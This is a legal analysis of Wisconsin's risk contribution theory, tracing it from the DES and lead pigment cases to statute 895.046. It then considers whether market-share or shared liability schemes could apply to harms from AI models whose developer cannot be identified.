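# Wisconsin's risk contribution theory and liability for harms that cannot be traced to one AI model

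## The unidentified manufacturer, from Sindell to Thomas v. Mallett

Risk contribution theory is a Wisconsin tort rule for victims who can prove what kind of product injured them but not who made it. A victim may sue a maker that helped create the risk, and the maker can be liable unless it shows that its product did not cause the injury. The Wisconsin Supreme Court devised the rule in 1984 for a prescription drug and extended it to the pigment in lead paint in *Thomas v. Mallett* (2005). Some writers on artificial intelligence now propose similar liability for harms that nobody can trace to one developer's model.

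In an ordinary lawsuit the same victim would lose. A plaintiff must prove causation in fact against a particular defendant, meaning that the harm would not have happened without that defendant's conduct. Justice Mosk (1980) started from this rule in *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories*, a California Supreme Court decision, writing that liability generally depends on showing that the defendant's own act, or something under its control, caused the injury. The plaintiff has to show that this defendant more likely than not made the product that caused the harm, which is easy when, for example, a bottle explodes and its label survives.

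Identifying the manufacturer is close to impossible when many firms sold the same product decades ago. The leading example is diethylstilbestrol, or DES, a synthetic hormone that doctors prescribed from 1947 to 1971 to prevent miscarriage. Some daughters of the women who took it developed a rare vaginal cancer, usually more than ten years after birth. In *Collins v. Eli Lilly & Co*, the case that created the Wisconsin rule, Justice Callow (1984) explained why these daughters could not name a manufacturer. The firms all used the same formula, many of the pills carried no clear markings, and pharmacists often filled prescriptions from whatever stock they had. Perhaps 300 companies sold DES over those 24 years. By the time the cancers appeared, records had vanished and witnesses had died.

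Lawyers can call this the unidentified-defendant problem. Under the ordinary rule, a firm that sold a fifth of all DES would win every such case, because there is only about a 20 percent chance that it made the pills a particular daughter's mother took. Yet its pills presumably caused about a fifth of all the injuries.

### California's answer: payment by market share

California's courts had already faced a small version of this problem in *Summers v. Tice* (1948). Two hunters negligently fired towards the plaintiff, a shot struck him in the eye, and nobody could tell whose gun it came from. The California Supreme Court required each hunter to prove that the shot was not his. Neither could, so both were jointly and severally liable, which meant the plaintiff could collect the whole award from either one.

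Judith Sindell asked the same court to treat drug companies like the hunters in *Summers*. Surgeons had removed a malignant tumour from her bladder, and she needed constant monitoring for precancerous growths. She had sued eleven companies, five of which remained in the appeal. Mosk, writing for a four-to-three majority, found that the comparison failed because everyone who could have shot the plaintiff in *Summers* was in court. About 200 companies had made DES, and quite possibly none of the five before him had made the pills in question.

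He also refused to treat the companies as partners in a common plan. They had relied on one another's tests and copied one another's marketing, but firms in many industries do that. He declined to hold them liable for following a shared industry standard, a theory that a federal court had suggested in a 1972 case against six makers of blasting caps. Those six made up virtually the whole American industry and had left some safety work to their trade association. The drug industry was far larger, and the Food and Drug Administration set many of its standards.

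Mosk considered the companies' share of sales rather than the number of firms. Sindell claimed that Eli Lilly and five or six other companies had sold 90 percent of the DES on the market. If she could prove that and sued those companies, the chance that the company responsible was missing from the case would be only 10 percent. He therefore required a plaintiff to sue the makers of a "substantial share" of the DES that her mother might have taken. Each company would then pay damages in proportion to its market share, unless it proved that it could not have made the pills. One company had already left the case by showing that it made no DES until after Sindell's birth.

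Under this rule, called market-share liability, a firm with a fifth of the sales pays a fifth of each award. Over many cases, its total payments should roughly match the harm its own pills caused. This justification depends on every firm's pills having been equally dangerous, since otherwise sales would be a poor guide to harm. DES met that condition because the pills shared a common formula.

Justice Richardson, dissenting, thought the scheme unfair because a defendant might have to pay even though it very probably had nothing to do with the plaintiff's injury. He also complained that the majority had not defined a "substantial" share of the market. A law review comment had suggested 75 to 80 percent, but Mosk declined to require that much and gave no other figure.

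### Wisconsin's answer: contribution to the risk

Therese Collins was 17 when surgeons in Wisconsin removed her uterus and part of her vagina. Her mother had taken DES in 1957, in 25-milligram pills, and at least 120 companies were selling pills of that size during the pregnancy. Callow agreed with the California court that the burden of proof should move to the makers. But he did not believe anyone could calculate the market shares, because companies had entered and left the business, some had no records, and no accurate national figures existed. A court would have to hold a second "mini-trial" on sales alone.

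He also found a flaw in the California court's reasoning. The court seemed to let each defendant's share grow so that the plaintiff could recover everything, which would make a firm pay for more harm than it had probably caused. In Wisconsin, market share became only one of the facts a jury may weigh when it divides the damages.

Callow found authority to change the law in Article I, section 9 of the Wisconsin Constitution, which entitles every person to "a certain remedy in the laws for all injuries, or wrongs". Courts had previously read this clause to let judges create a remedy where no adequate one existed. The companies argued that the legislature should make such a change. Callow answered that courts had made the common law and could modify it when justice required.

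He gave three policy reasons. Every company that produced or marketed DES had added to the risk and so bore some blame. A company could also bear the cost of an injury better than the injured woman could, because it could insure itself, absorb the award or raise its prices. Finally, the prospect of paying damages would encourage drug companies to test their products properly, which is important because patients can't test drugs themselves.

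The first of these reasons has a limit that later became central to the argument in *Thomas*. The law professor Glen Robinson had proposed in 1982 that creating an unreasonable risk should be enough for liability, even if the firm could not have hurt the particular plaintiff. In a footnote, Callow declined to go that far and still required that a company "reasonably could have contributed in some way to the actual injury". He accepted that some innocent companies might fail to clear themselves, because he considered this necessary to give plaintiffs an adequate remedy. He also said the method could apply in cases factually similar to those about DES, and for two decades it was unclear how similar they had to be.

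### Steven Thomas and the seven pigment companies

Steven Thomas, born in June 1990, spent his early childhood in old houses in Milwaukee. At 14 months his blood contained 18 micrograms of lead per deciliter. This rose to 40 in April 1992 and 49 in July 1993, when he spent five days in hospital for chelation, a treatment that removes lead from the body. Within weeks the level was rising again, from 13 to between 33 and 40. The federal Centers for Disease Control associated levels as low as 10 with reduced intelligence. A paediatrics professor who testified for Thomas described his cognitive deficits as permanent and expected him to need medical monitoring for life. The Wisconsin Supreme Court set out this history at ¶¶ 6–11 and 31.

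Two of the houses were built in 1900 and 1905. One landlord's insurer settled with Thomas for $62,652.55 and another's for $261,520. A third insurer avoided liability because its policy excluded pollution. That left seven companies: American Cyanamid, Atlantic Richfield, ConAgra, DuPont, NL Industries, SCM Chemicals and Sherwin-Williams. All had made white lead carbonate, the main lead pigment in older house paint, or had succeeded to businesses that made it. Thomas conceded that he could not say who made the pigment he had swallowed (¶ 17).

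The trial judge ruled for the companies without a trial, and the court of appeals agreed. The justices therefore had to read the disputed evidence in Thomas's favour, and their account of the industry describes what a jury might find. That account was still damaging to the companies. Sherwin-Williams printed a French expert's warning in 1904 that lead paint was poisonous to people living in a painted house, and began making white lead carbonate six years later (¶ 45). Glidden, whose business SCM later took over, recommended lead paint for nurseries in 1942 (¶ 91).

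The court let Thomas proceed by four votes to two. The industry evidence supported the view that each company had added to the risk, and the companies could again bear the cost better than the child. Callow's point about testing did not apply, because lead house paint had been illegal for decades and there was nothing left to test. The majority said so in note 44 and added a third reason, which was to deter knowingly wrongful conduct.

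#### Why the landlords' money did not end the case

The companies argued that Collins had been entitled to a new rule only because she would otherwise have had no remedy against anyone, whereas Thomas had already recovered from two landlords' insurers. The majority answered that the remedy clause covers "all injuries, or wrongs", and that Thomas was complaining of two wrongs, because the landlords had let the paint decay and the companies had made and promoted a poisonous pigment. Payment for the landlords' negligence therefore did not excuse the companies (¶¶ 121–124). The majority also worried that later victims would collect less than Thomas had, since insurers could now rely on pollution exclusions and some landlords could gain immunity with a "lead-safe" certificate (¶¶ 115–117).

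Justice Wilcox objected in dissent that the companies were asking for the normal rules of proof, not claiming that the landlords' payments excused them. They argued that a plaintiff with someone else to sue had a weaker case for changing those rules. Wilcox was persuasive on this narrower point. A settlement with one wrongdoer does not release another because there were two wrongs, but that does not show why the second claim should need less proof than usual. The majority had to rely on the policy reasons from *Collins* to justify that.

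#### Conspiracy and enterprise liability

Thomas had made two other claims against the same defendants. One was that the companies had conspired through the Lead Industries Association, a trade body founded in 1928, to hide the danger from the public. The association had promoted lead paint heavily in a campaign from 1938 to 1952. But Thomas could not say when the companies had agreed to do anything unlawful, who took part, or when the others joined, and the court held at ¶¶ 171–172 that a trade association's acts are not automatically those of its members.

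Thomas also argued enterprise liability, a theory from the blasting-cap litigation that holds a whole industry liable for its inadequate safety standard. The majority rejected it at ¶ 174 because Thomas had not shown that the industry was small and concentrated. Paint companies competed fiercely and kept their formulas secret. Risk contribution theory requires neither an agreement among companies nor a common standard, since each company is liable for its own decision to make or sell the pigment.

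### When are two products interchangeable?

The companies' most technical objection was that white lead carbonate, unlike DES, was not fungible, or interchangeable. DES had one formula, while white lead carbonate came in three chemical compounds that differed in particle size, density and ability to cover a surface.

The majority held at ¶¶ 139–140 that products can be fungible without being chemically identical. It relied on Paul Mushak, a toxicologist who testified for Thomas that the differences between the compounds do not affect how the body takes up the lead. The relevant ingredient was the lead they all contained. The companies' own expert disagreed, but at this stage of the case the court had to assume that Mushak was right.

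The justices then borrowed an analysis from the legal scholar Allen Rostron, who had complained in 2004 that courts were obsessed with the word "fungible" and had never explained it properly. He distinguished three senses, which the majority took up at ¶¶ 142–148:

- **Same function.** A car horn and a saxophone will both do for making noise on New Year's Eve, though few people would dance to the horn. Every form of white lead carbonate gave paint its covering power, and the court treated the variations as matters of degree.
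- **Physically indistinguishable.** Two colas look different in their cans and much the same in a glass. A chemist might separate two white leads under a microscope, but the court asked what a consumer or an injured child could tell from the paint.
- **Same degree of risk.** The answer here can depend on the unit. Every milligram of DES was equally dangerous, but the pills came in different strengths. The court considered all white lead carbonates "identically defective" because all of them contained lead.

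Similar function or appearance explains why a victim cannot identify the manufacturer, while equal risk makes it fair to charge each firm according to its sales. The majority's finding on risk is the weakest of the three. Wilcox pointed out at ¶¶ 183–184 that the compounds contained different amounts of lead, and that two batches covering the same area of wall could differ greatly in lead content. A New York court, refusing to apply market-share liability to lead paint in 1999, had noted that some paints contained 10 percent lead pigment and others 50 percent. Mushak's evidence does not meet this objection, because it concerns what the body does with lead once a child has swallowed it and shows little about how much lead was in the flake.

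The majority gave a partial answer in note 49, again drawing on Rostron. Wisconsin does not tie payment to market share alone, so a jury can consider that one product was more dangerous than another. Unequal risk is therefore less of an obstacle there than in California.

Wilcox also thought that a test based on a common ingredient had no limit. At ¶ 247 he took up Sherwin-Williams's examples of a shooting victim who might sue every steel company and a person burned by drain cleaner who might sue every producer of sodium hydroxide. The steel example is weak because the majority relied on a shared poison, and steel is not what injures a shooting victim. The drain cleaner example is harder to dismiss because sodium hydroxide itself causes the burn.

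### Paying for harm a company could not have caused

The dissenters objected mainly that the period of possible exposure was too long for a manufacturer to clear itself. Collins's mother had taken DES during a nine-month pregnancy, so a company could escape liability by showing that it was not selling the drug in those months. The houses where Thomas lived were built in 1900 and 1905, and lead paint remained lawful for household use until the 1970s. One house had 18 layers of paint, 16 of them containing lead, and nobody knew when painters had applied the layers that poisoned him.

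Wilcox reviewed the companies' histories at ¶¶ 191–196. DuPont made white lead carbonate only from 1917 to 1924. Sherwin-Williams made it from 1910 to 1947 and Glidden from 1924 to 1958, while the claim against American Cyanamid concerned production after 1971. If the harmful layer of paint was applied in 1912, only Sherwin-Williams among these four could have supplied the pigment. The others would be innocent of this injury but unable to prove it. Wilcox thought defendants no longer had a realistic chance of exculpation, which means proving that their product could not have been the one involved. He accused the majority of adopting the same theory of Robinson's that Callow had rejected. Pennsylvania's highest court had refused market-share liability for lead pigment in 1997 for much the same reason.

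Justice Prosser joined that dissent and added constitutional objections. He argued that a presumption no company could rebut denied them due process, the guarantee of fair legal procedure. He also thought it arbitrary that a surviving company with small sales in Wisconsin might pay while a large local producer escaped liability because it had gone out of business (¶¶ 304–305).

The length of the period did not persuade the majority. At ¶ 152 it described the companies as asking to be excused because they "got away with it for too long". That is a fair reply to a firm that sold the pigment for decades, but a poor one to DuPont, which sold it for seven years and cannot show that the pigment at issue dates from other years. At ¶ 164 the majority admitted more candidly that the procedure could draw in innocent companies, "particularly given the significantly larger time span", and repeated Callow's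 statement that this had to be accepted to provide an adequate remedy. Thomas would still have to prove that white lead carbonate, rather than another source of lead or another cause, had injured him, and the companies could contest that before a jury.

Both sides claimed to be applying Callow's requirement that a defendant reasonably could have contributed to the actual injury. For the majority, a company met it if it had sold the pigment at some time while the houses stood and could not rule itself out. Wilcox wanted evidence connecting each company with the period when the harmful paint went on. *Collins* gives each side some support. The court allowed the claim there even though at least 120 companies had sold the relevant pill and the chance that any one of them had supplied Collins's mother was often tiny, which favors the majority. But those companies had been selling the pill when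 she took it, which favors Wilcox.

The majority declined to decide the constitutional questions before the facts were settled. It sent the case back to Milwaukee for trial (¶ 166).

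## How a risk contribution claim works and how later law narrowed it

At trial, Thomas would have to prove almost everything an ordinary plaintiff must, except which company made the pigment. Butler (2005), in *Thomas Ex Rel. Gramling v. Mallett*, listed the elements of negligence and strict liability claims. Negligence depends on how carefully a company behaved, while under strict liability a company can lose because its product was defective, even if it took every care.

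For negligence, ¶ 161 required Thomas to prove that:

1. he ingested white lead carbonate;
2. the white lead carbonate caused his injuries;
3. the companies produced or marketed the type he ingested; and
4. their conduct in doing so breached a legal duty they owed him.

The theory relaxes the third element. Thomas could not tell one type of white lead carbonate from another, so he had to show only that the companies produced or marketed the pigment at some time while the houses stood. He also did not need to sue more than one of them.

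For strict liability, the plaintiff had to prove that the pigment was defective when it left the company, that it was unreasonably dangerous to consumers, and that the defect was a cause of the injury (¶ 162). The plaintiff also had to prove that the company was in the business of selling the pigment and expected it to reach consumers without substantial change.

### Proving that the pigment caused the injury

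Under either claim, the plaintiff had to prove causation by the usual standard of more likely than not (¶ 156). To establish what was on the walls, an electron microscopist first analyzed the paint layers and found no detectable sulfur or chromium. According to Mushak, the toxicologist, this ruled out lead sulfate and lead chromate, the other main lead pigments in house paint (¶ 12).

Thomas's cognitive deficits were harder to connect to the lead. Unlike the rare cancer in the DES cases, they were not a "signature injury", meaning one that points to a particular cause. The companies had evidence that genetics, complications at birth, severe deprivation or child abuse could produce similar deficits. Butler thought this made Thomas's case harder to prove to a jury but was no reason to deny him the theory (¶¶ 155–157). He even suggested that the companies might "attack and eviscerate" the claim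 on this ground.

The case went to trial in 2007, and the jury found for the companies. It accepted that Thomas had ingested white lead carbonate but not that the pigment had injured him.

The negligence list relaxes causation in another way. An ordinary plaintiff must connect the injury to the defendant's careless act, but Thomas had to connect it only to the substance. Sherwin-Williams later argued that a jury should decide whether the company's negligence had caused the harm. St. Eve (2021), in *Burton v. E.I. du Pont de Nemours and Company, Inc*, rejected that argument for the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Wisconsin. She reasoned that the majority in *Thomas* must have meant the wording it used, because one of the dissenters had criticized that same wording.

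### How a company clears itself

Once the plaintiff has proved these elements, the burden of proof shifts to the companies. Each must show that it probably did not produce or market the pigment during the relevant period, or did not do so in the area where the house stands (¶ 163). Callow had placed this burden on the drug companies in *Collins* because they had better access to sales records than a patient did. A company that cannot meet the burden because its records no longer exist can still be held liable.

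This can lead to different outcomes for equally innocent companies. Suppose two firms never sold pigment in Milwaukee, but only one kept its sales ledgers. The firm with the ledgers can use them to clear itself, while the other may have to pay damages.

The companies in *Burton* also tried a method they called chemical exculpation. Their experts compared paint samples from the plaintiffs' childhood homes with the companies' old formulas and testified that the two differed. Three companies lost anyway, but the jury found a fourth, Atlantic Richfield, not liable. Justice Prosser overstated the point when he predicted in *Thomas* that plaintiffs would find it nearly impossible to lose, as the verdicts for Atlantic Richfield and for the companies in Thomas's own case show.

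### Dividing the damages

In *Collins*, Callow asked juries to compare the fault of the companies that fail to clear themselves, so what each one pays does not depend only on its sales. Juries may consider whether a company tested the drug, how much it helped to win government approval, whether it led the industry or followed, and its market share. They may also consider any warnings it gave, any sales it made after it should have known of the danger, and any steps it took to reduce the risk. Trial judges may allow other factors. Butler did not adapt the list to pigment because none of the parties had raised the subject.

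A hypothetical example shows how much the choice of rule matters. A victim proves $1,000,000 in damages. Three surviving manufacturers had 60, 25 and 5 percent of the market, and the firms that sold the other 10 percent no longer exist.

Under market-share liability, if each company owes only its own share (several liability), the three pay $600,000, $250,000 and $50,000. The victim does not recover the remaining $100,000. A victim who sued only the second company would probably recover nothing in California, because 25 percent is unlikely to count as a substantial share of the market.

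In Wisconsin, under *Collins* as Callow wrote it in 1984, the same victim could sue the second company alone and collect the full $1,000,000. The company could protect itself by bringing the other two into the case, and the jury would then divide the damages, though not necessarily by market share. If the second company had kept selling after it learned of the danger, while the largest had warned its customers, a jury might assign the second company half the fault, and it would owe $500,000.

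Callow expected most plaintiffs to sue several companies anyway, because a lone defendant might be unable to pay, or might clear itself after the deadline for suing the others had passed.

#### The 51 percent rule

In 1995 the Wisconsin Legislature made it harder to recover the whole sum from one company by amending the state's comparative negligence statute, section 895.045. A defendant responsible for 51 percent or more of the total causal negligence is now jointly and severally liable for the whole award, while any other defendant owes only its own percentage.

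If the jury in the example divides liability by market share, the second company therefore owes $250,000, as it would under several liability. The largest company, with 60 percent, could still have to pay the full $1,000,000.

But if the jury hears about only one company, the answer depends on whether jurors can assign fault to firms that are not in court. Wisconsin courts have let juries count the fault of an employer whose liability was limited to workers' compensation, and of a defendant whom the judge had already dismissed. By the same reasoning, the company in court could try to prove that the absent manufacturers were negligent too. If it succeeds, its percentage of fault falls and the victim loses the difference. Callow's promise of full recovery from one company probably holds only if that attempt fails, because the company then carries all the causal negligence and owes the full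 damages.

In *Fuchsgruber v. Custom Accessories, Inc* (Sykes, 2001), the Wisconsin Supreme Court held that the 1995 amendment did not apply to strict product liability, which left plaintiffs a reason to prefer that claim. The legislature removed most of that advantage in 2011. *Wisconsin Modifies Toxic Tort Litigation Law*, a client alert from the law firm Hinshaw, lists the application of comparative negligence to strict liability among that year's changes.

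Under the new calculation, the jury decides how much of the injury came from the defective product and how responsible each company was for the defect, and the judge multiplies the two figures. Suppose the jury attributes 80 percent of the injury to the pigment and the rest to a careless landlord. A company with 60 percent of the responsibility for the defect then has 48 percent of the total. That is below the threshold, so it owes only $480,000.

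### The lead pigment cases after *Thomas*

The Wisconsin Supreme Court itself narrowed the pigment cases in 2009, in *Godoy v. E.I. du Pont de Nemours & Co*. Ruben Baez Godoy, another child with lead poisoning, argued that white lead carbonate was defective in design because it contained lead. The court ruled that the lead could not be a design defect because white lead carbonate cannot exist without it. As St. Eve recounts, the court also refused to let Godoy describe the product as "residential paint pigment", because risk contribution theory covers only products that are fungible and identically defective. Plaintiffs could still argue that the companies had failed to warn people.

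*Thomas* had left constitutional objections to risk contribution theory unresolved. In 2010 a federal trial judge in Milwaukee ruled in *Gibson v. American Cyanamid Co.* that applying it to a pigment company violated due process. Before the appeal was decided, the state legislature passed section 895.046, which largely abolished the theory for lead pigment, and in 2013 it extended the statute to lawsuits already under way.

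The Seventh Circuit reversed the trial judge in 2014. It held that *Thomas* did not violate the federal Constitution, and that the new statute could not extinguish Gibson's pending claim because he had a vested right in it under the Wisconsin Constitution. The Wisconsin Supreme Court considered the second question in 2016 and split three to three, so the federal courts kept following *Gibson*.

#### Three $2 million verdicts

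These rulings left a window from 2005 to 2011 in which plaintiffs could rely on *Thomas* against the pigment companies. About 170 people sued. The first three to reach trial were Glenn Burton, Ravon Owens and Cesar Sifuentes, who had lived as young children in Milwaukee homes built between 1899 and 1922. Their blood lead levels peaked at 31 to 53 micrograms per deciliter.

In 2019 a federal jury awarded each of them $2 million against DuPont, Sherwin-Williams and Armstrong Containers, which had inherited the liabilities of a Chicago pigment maker. The trial judge, Lynn Adelman, had planned a second stage in which the jury would apply Callow's factors. The three companies instead agreed to assign 12.5 percent of the liability to National Lead, a major pigment maker that had settled before trial, and to accept joint and several liability for the rest.

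St. Eve reversed the verdicts in 2021 because Adelman had made three legal errors.

The first concerned the difference between pigment and paint. All three companies had made both. Adelman let the jury hold them liable for selling paint that contained another firm's pigment, reasoning that this counted as "marketing" pigment. St. Eve disagreed, comparing this to saying that a bookseller markets paper. Different paints are not interchangeable, so the main reason for the theory did not apply to them. A company remained liable for its own pigment, even when it was in another company's paint.

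The distinction mattered most to DuPont, which stopped making white lead carbonate in 1924 but sold lead paint until 1966. Adelman's ruling, less than six weeks before trial, exposed the company to liability for nearly half a century of sales. DuPont's chemistry expert had prepared opinions only on the formulas used up to 1924, and the plaintiffs' lawyers pointed this out to the jury.

The second error was to allow a negligence claim without a defective product. Adelman had already decided that the companies had no duty to warn the plaintiffs' families, because parents in the 1990s knew that children should not eat paint chips. But he let the jury decide whether it had been careless to sell the pigment for homes at all. Wisconsin law requires a negligence claim over a product to identify a defect in its design, manufacture or warnings, and the plaintiffs had no defect left to allege.

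Adelman's third error was to judge the need for warnings differently in strict liability. He asked what buyers of paint had known when the companies sold it, decades before the plaintiffs were born. St. Eve held that he should have asked what the plaintiffs and their caregivers knew. The plaintiffs had also presented no evidence that warnings would have changed what anyone bought.

St. Eve's answer to the third question is hard on victims of a hazard that emerges slowly. The people who chose the paint may have needed a warning, but the plaintiffs were children who were exposed after the danger had become common knowledge, and whose parents had not chosen the paint. A company can therefore escape a duty to warn if the public learns of the danger after the paint is on the walls but before the plaintiff is exposed.

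Sherwin-Williams won outright. Armstrong won on strict liability and obtained a new trial on negligence, while DuPont obtained a new trial on both claims. St. Eve also faulted Adelman for not checking whether an expert's method was reliable before admitting the expert's estimate that each plaintiff had lost at least 10 IQ points.

On March 2, 2022, Adelman entered judgment for all the defendants against all of the roughly 170 plaintiffs. He explained his reasoning that August in *Burton v. American Cyanamid Co* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Wisconsin, 2022). More than 150 of the plaintiffs had never had their own claims tested, but Adelman considered them bound by his ruling, in the cases of four others, that the companies had no duty to warn consumers in the 1990s or later. The plaintiffs challenged this, and the first three also argued that parents had known about paint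 chips but not about all the other ways lead paint can poison a child. By then the dispute was about warnings and who was bound by earlier rulings, and no longer about the plaintiffs' inability to name the manufacturer, which had been the issue in *Thomas*.

### What section 895.046 requires

Section 895.046 now governs new claims. In it, the Wisconsin Legislature called *Thomas* "an improperly expansive application" of *Collins* and restored the ordinary rule that a plaintiff must identify the company whose product caused the harm. A plaintiff who cannot do so may recover only if all of these conditions hold:

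- The plaintiff has no lawful way to seek redress from anyone else.
- Only a manufactured product chemically and physically identical to the one at issue can cause the injury.
- The defendant made, distributed, sold or promoted a complete product of that kind, in the form the plaintiff used or encountered.
- The defendant did so in the area where the injury occurred and during the period when the harmful product was made or sold.
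- The product had no label or distinctive feature that identified the company.
- The plaintiff has sued manufacturers that together made at least 80 percent of the chemically identical products sold in Wisconsin during that period.
- No more than 25 years passed between the defendant's last dealings in the product and the date the claim arose.

Liability is several only, so no company pays another's share.

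Thomas would have failed the first condition because he could sue his landlords, and the second because many things can cause cognitive deficits. DuPont would also have escaped liability under the 25-year limit because it stopped making the pigment in 1924.

The legislature said it was preserving *Collins*, and St. Eve describes the statute the same way. But Therese Collins probably could not have met the 80 percent condition. The statute requires a plaintiff to measure the market before she can recover anything, a task Callow had thought nearly impossible for DES.

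In the invented example, a victim could no longer sue the second company alone. Suing the two largest companies would be enough, since together they had 85 percent of the market. The court would then divide liability between them, but the statute does not specify how, or who bears the 15 percent that belonged to other firms. If the two companies cover the whole award in proportion to their sales, they owe about $706,000 and $294,000. If the victim goes without the other firms' 15 percent, the two companies owe $600,000 and $250,000.

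The same 2011 law rewrote the elements of strict liability in section 895.047. A plaintiff who alleges a defective design must now show that the manufacturer could have adopted a reasonable alternative. The list of elements in ¶ 162 of *Thomas* is therefore out of date for new claims.

#### Whether the statute covers AI

Section 895.046 applies beyond paint and drugs, to any lawsuit alleging that the manufacturer, distributor, seller or promoter of a product is liable for harm to a person or property, including suits for nuisance or unjust enrichment. The statute does not define "product". If a Wisconsin court treats an AI model as one, a claim against its developer for such harm falls under it.

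The plaintiff would then have to show that the products were chemically and physically identical. Software has no chemical composition, so read literally, the exception could never apply to an AI model. A court might instead ask whether two models were identical in some sense suited to software, but the legislature said it wanted to keep the exception narrow.

A plaintiff could try to avoid the statute by arguing that an AI model is a service. But *Collins*, *Thomas* and *Godoy* all concerned products, so the plaintiff would be asking a court to extend the theory to services after the legislature had rejected extending it from a drug to a pigment. *Gibson* would not help, because it protected claims that people already had when the legislature changed the law.

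## Proposals to share liability when the responsible AI model is unknown

People who say that no single AI model caused a harm may mean any of four things:

- One model caused the harm, but nobody knows which. Criminals download a model, run it on their own computers and use it to attack a hospital's network. Investigators can tell that the attackers used AI, but not whose.
- Several models caused it together. A pharmacy runs out of insulin after one company's AI agent lowers a sales forecast, another company's agent trims the order and a third company's agent sends the delivery elsewhere.
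- One known model caused it, but the developer, the deployer and a user all played a part. In *St. Clair v. X.AI Holdings Corp.*, a case in federal court in New York, the plaintiff alleges that a chatbot altered photographs of her into sexually explicit images when users asked it to. She sued the chatbot's maker and not the users, according to Mondaq's *How will courts address potential liability against AI companies*.
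- Nobody knows whether AI caused it at all. A teenager with a history of mental illness dies by suicide after long conversations with a chatbot, and might have done so without them.

Only the hospital faces the unidentified-defendant problem. It can prove that an AI model did the damage and lacks only the developer's name. The pharmacy may know every company involved, and St. Clair knows which company's chatbot she is complaining about. The teenager's parents also know the company, but they cannot show that its chatbot caused the harm. Risk contribution theory would not help them, because it still requires plaintiffs to prove that the product caused the injury, the point on which Steven Thomas lost at trial.

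### Lior's case for market-share liability

Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, argued that courts could use market-share liability in cases like the hospital's, where it is unclear which AI company is responsible. Her essay *Holding AI Accountable* (University of Chicago Law Review Online, 2024) relied on *Sindell* and the DES cases and did not mention *Thomas*. Nobody appears to have published an argument for applying Wisconsin's version to AI, and no court is known to have considered one, although a plaintiff may have raised it in an unnoticed filing.

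Lior argued, in part, that different companies' AI systems resemble one another. She also argued that a few very large, mostly American companies dominate the industry, which would make it easier to sue the makers of a "substantial share" of the market, as *Sindell* requires. A plaintiff might cover most of the AI market by suing five or six companies.

But the industry's concentration helps least with the models that are hardest to trace. A company that runs its model on its own servers can log what each customer does with it. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) points out that victims of a cyberattack will often find it harder to show which model the attackers used if its developer has published the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone can then run a copy in private. The hospital would therefore need to sue the developers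 whose models criminals could have downloaded, and these may not be the companies with the largest sales.

Lior thought market-share liability was especially suitable for harms that surface years later, as the DES cancers did. Her examples were AI-assisted gene editing and undetected errors in facial recognition. These cases resemble DES only if the records showing which model was used are lost. A clinic that used AI to design a treatment presumably knew whose model it was using, as did a police force that bought a facial recognition system. If they keep their contracts, the victim can identify the developer decades later.

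#### Would companies keep better records?

Lior also expected the rule to encourage AI companies to document and track their products, but the arithmetic supports a weaker claim. Suppose criminals use AI in 100 attacks that each cause $1 million in damage, and a developer with a tenth of the market supplied the model for ten of them. Under the ordinary rule, the developer pays nothing if nobody can trace the attacks, but $10 million if good records link it to those ten.

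Under market-share liability, the developer would pay $100,000 towards each of the 100 awards, for a total of $10 million. With good records, it would clear itself in 90 cases and pay in full in the other ten, for the same total. The rule therefore removes the reward for losing records but doesn't reward this developer for keeping them. A developer with the same market share would save $6 million by keeping records if its model was behind only four attacks, but would save $10 million by keeping none if its model was behind 20.

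A legislature could address missing records by requiring AI developers to keep them. The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, a model bill for American states, would require developers of the most capable models to keep logs and test results for at least six years. If a developer could not produce them, a court could count the missing records against it when deciding whether its model was defective. The bill does not allow the same inference about whose model caused the harm, so it would not solve the problem of identifying the responsible model.

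Ramakrishnan worries about the same incentive, because publishing the weights is the riskier choice but may protect a developer from liability. Ramakrishnan defends negligence as the main rule for AI partly because a jury could find that choice careless, whereas under strict liability the developer's care would not matter. The risk of a negligence finding is a real threat to a developer that expects victims to identify it, but a much weaker one to a developer that expects to stay anonymous. Market-share liability would also reach the developer that expects to stay anonymous.

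#### Self-driving cars and online nuisance

Lior cited two earlier proposals to extend market-share liability to new technology. One would hold the whole industry behind a particular type of autonomous vehicle liable for all unavoidable accidents involving that type. The other would apply the doctrine to technology companies that create a "cyber nuisance" for their users, by analogy with the tort of nuisance, which covers things such as noise and pollution.

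Neither proposal depends on the responsible company being unknown. People can usually identify a crashed car's manufacturer, and they generally know which online services they use. Lior argued instead that companies that learn from one another's experience and follow the same safety standards all bear some moral responsibility when a flawed product reaches the market. That argument is closer to enterprise liability, which Mosk rejected in *Sindell* and the Wisconsin majority rejected in *Thomas*. It may be a good reason to make an industry pay for its accidents, but it is not the reason that persuaded either court.

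### Spreading the cost across the industry

*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes another way to make AI companies pay for harm they did not cause. If a company caused a catastrophe and could not pay all the damages, the other leading AI companies would cover the rest. Each would contribute according to its riskiness, which a formula might estimate from its computing power, the size of its models and its AI revenue. The proposal is based on state guaranty associations, which pay policyholders when an insurance company fails.

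If a company caused $30 billion of damage and could pay only $10 billion, its competitors would divide the remaining $20 billion, so each would have a reason to monitor the others. But a company may take more risks if its competitors share the cost. Friedman's main answer is to make the responsible company spend all its own money first.

Friedman's scheme applies only after a court has found a particular company liable, so it would not help a hospital that cannot identify one. It also goes further than *Collins*, because companies would have to pay even if everyone knew that their models had not contributed to the harm.

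A compensation fund could pay the hospital without a named defendant. Hilbert (2026), in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, suggests three precedents for cases in which several companies contributed to an AI system:

- Superfund, the American program for cleaning up toxic waste, makes each contributor pay its share unless it can show otherwise. Courts can even charge one polluter for the whole cleanup if nobody can divide the harm.
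- The federal vaccine program taxes every dose and presumes in some cases that the vaccine caused the injury.
- Nuclear operators all pay into a common insurance pool.

A scheme like Superfund would suit the pharmacy better than the hospital, because someone must still work out who contributed to the site. About 60 percent of the vaccine program's awards come from settlements in which the government has not found that the vaccine caused the injury, so a similar fund for AI might pay the teenager's parents as well as the hospital.

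The drawback of a flat tax is that careful developers pay as much as careless ones. Juries applying *Collins* could make a company pay more for ignoring a known danger, but a fund would need a variable tax to do the same. Hilbert proposes such funds to supplement liability based on fault, so victims could still sue developers they can identify.

### When several models cause the harm together

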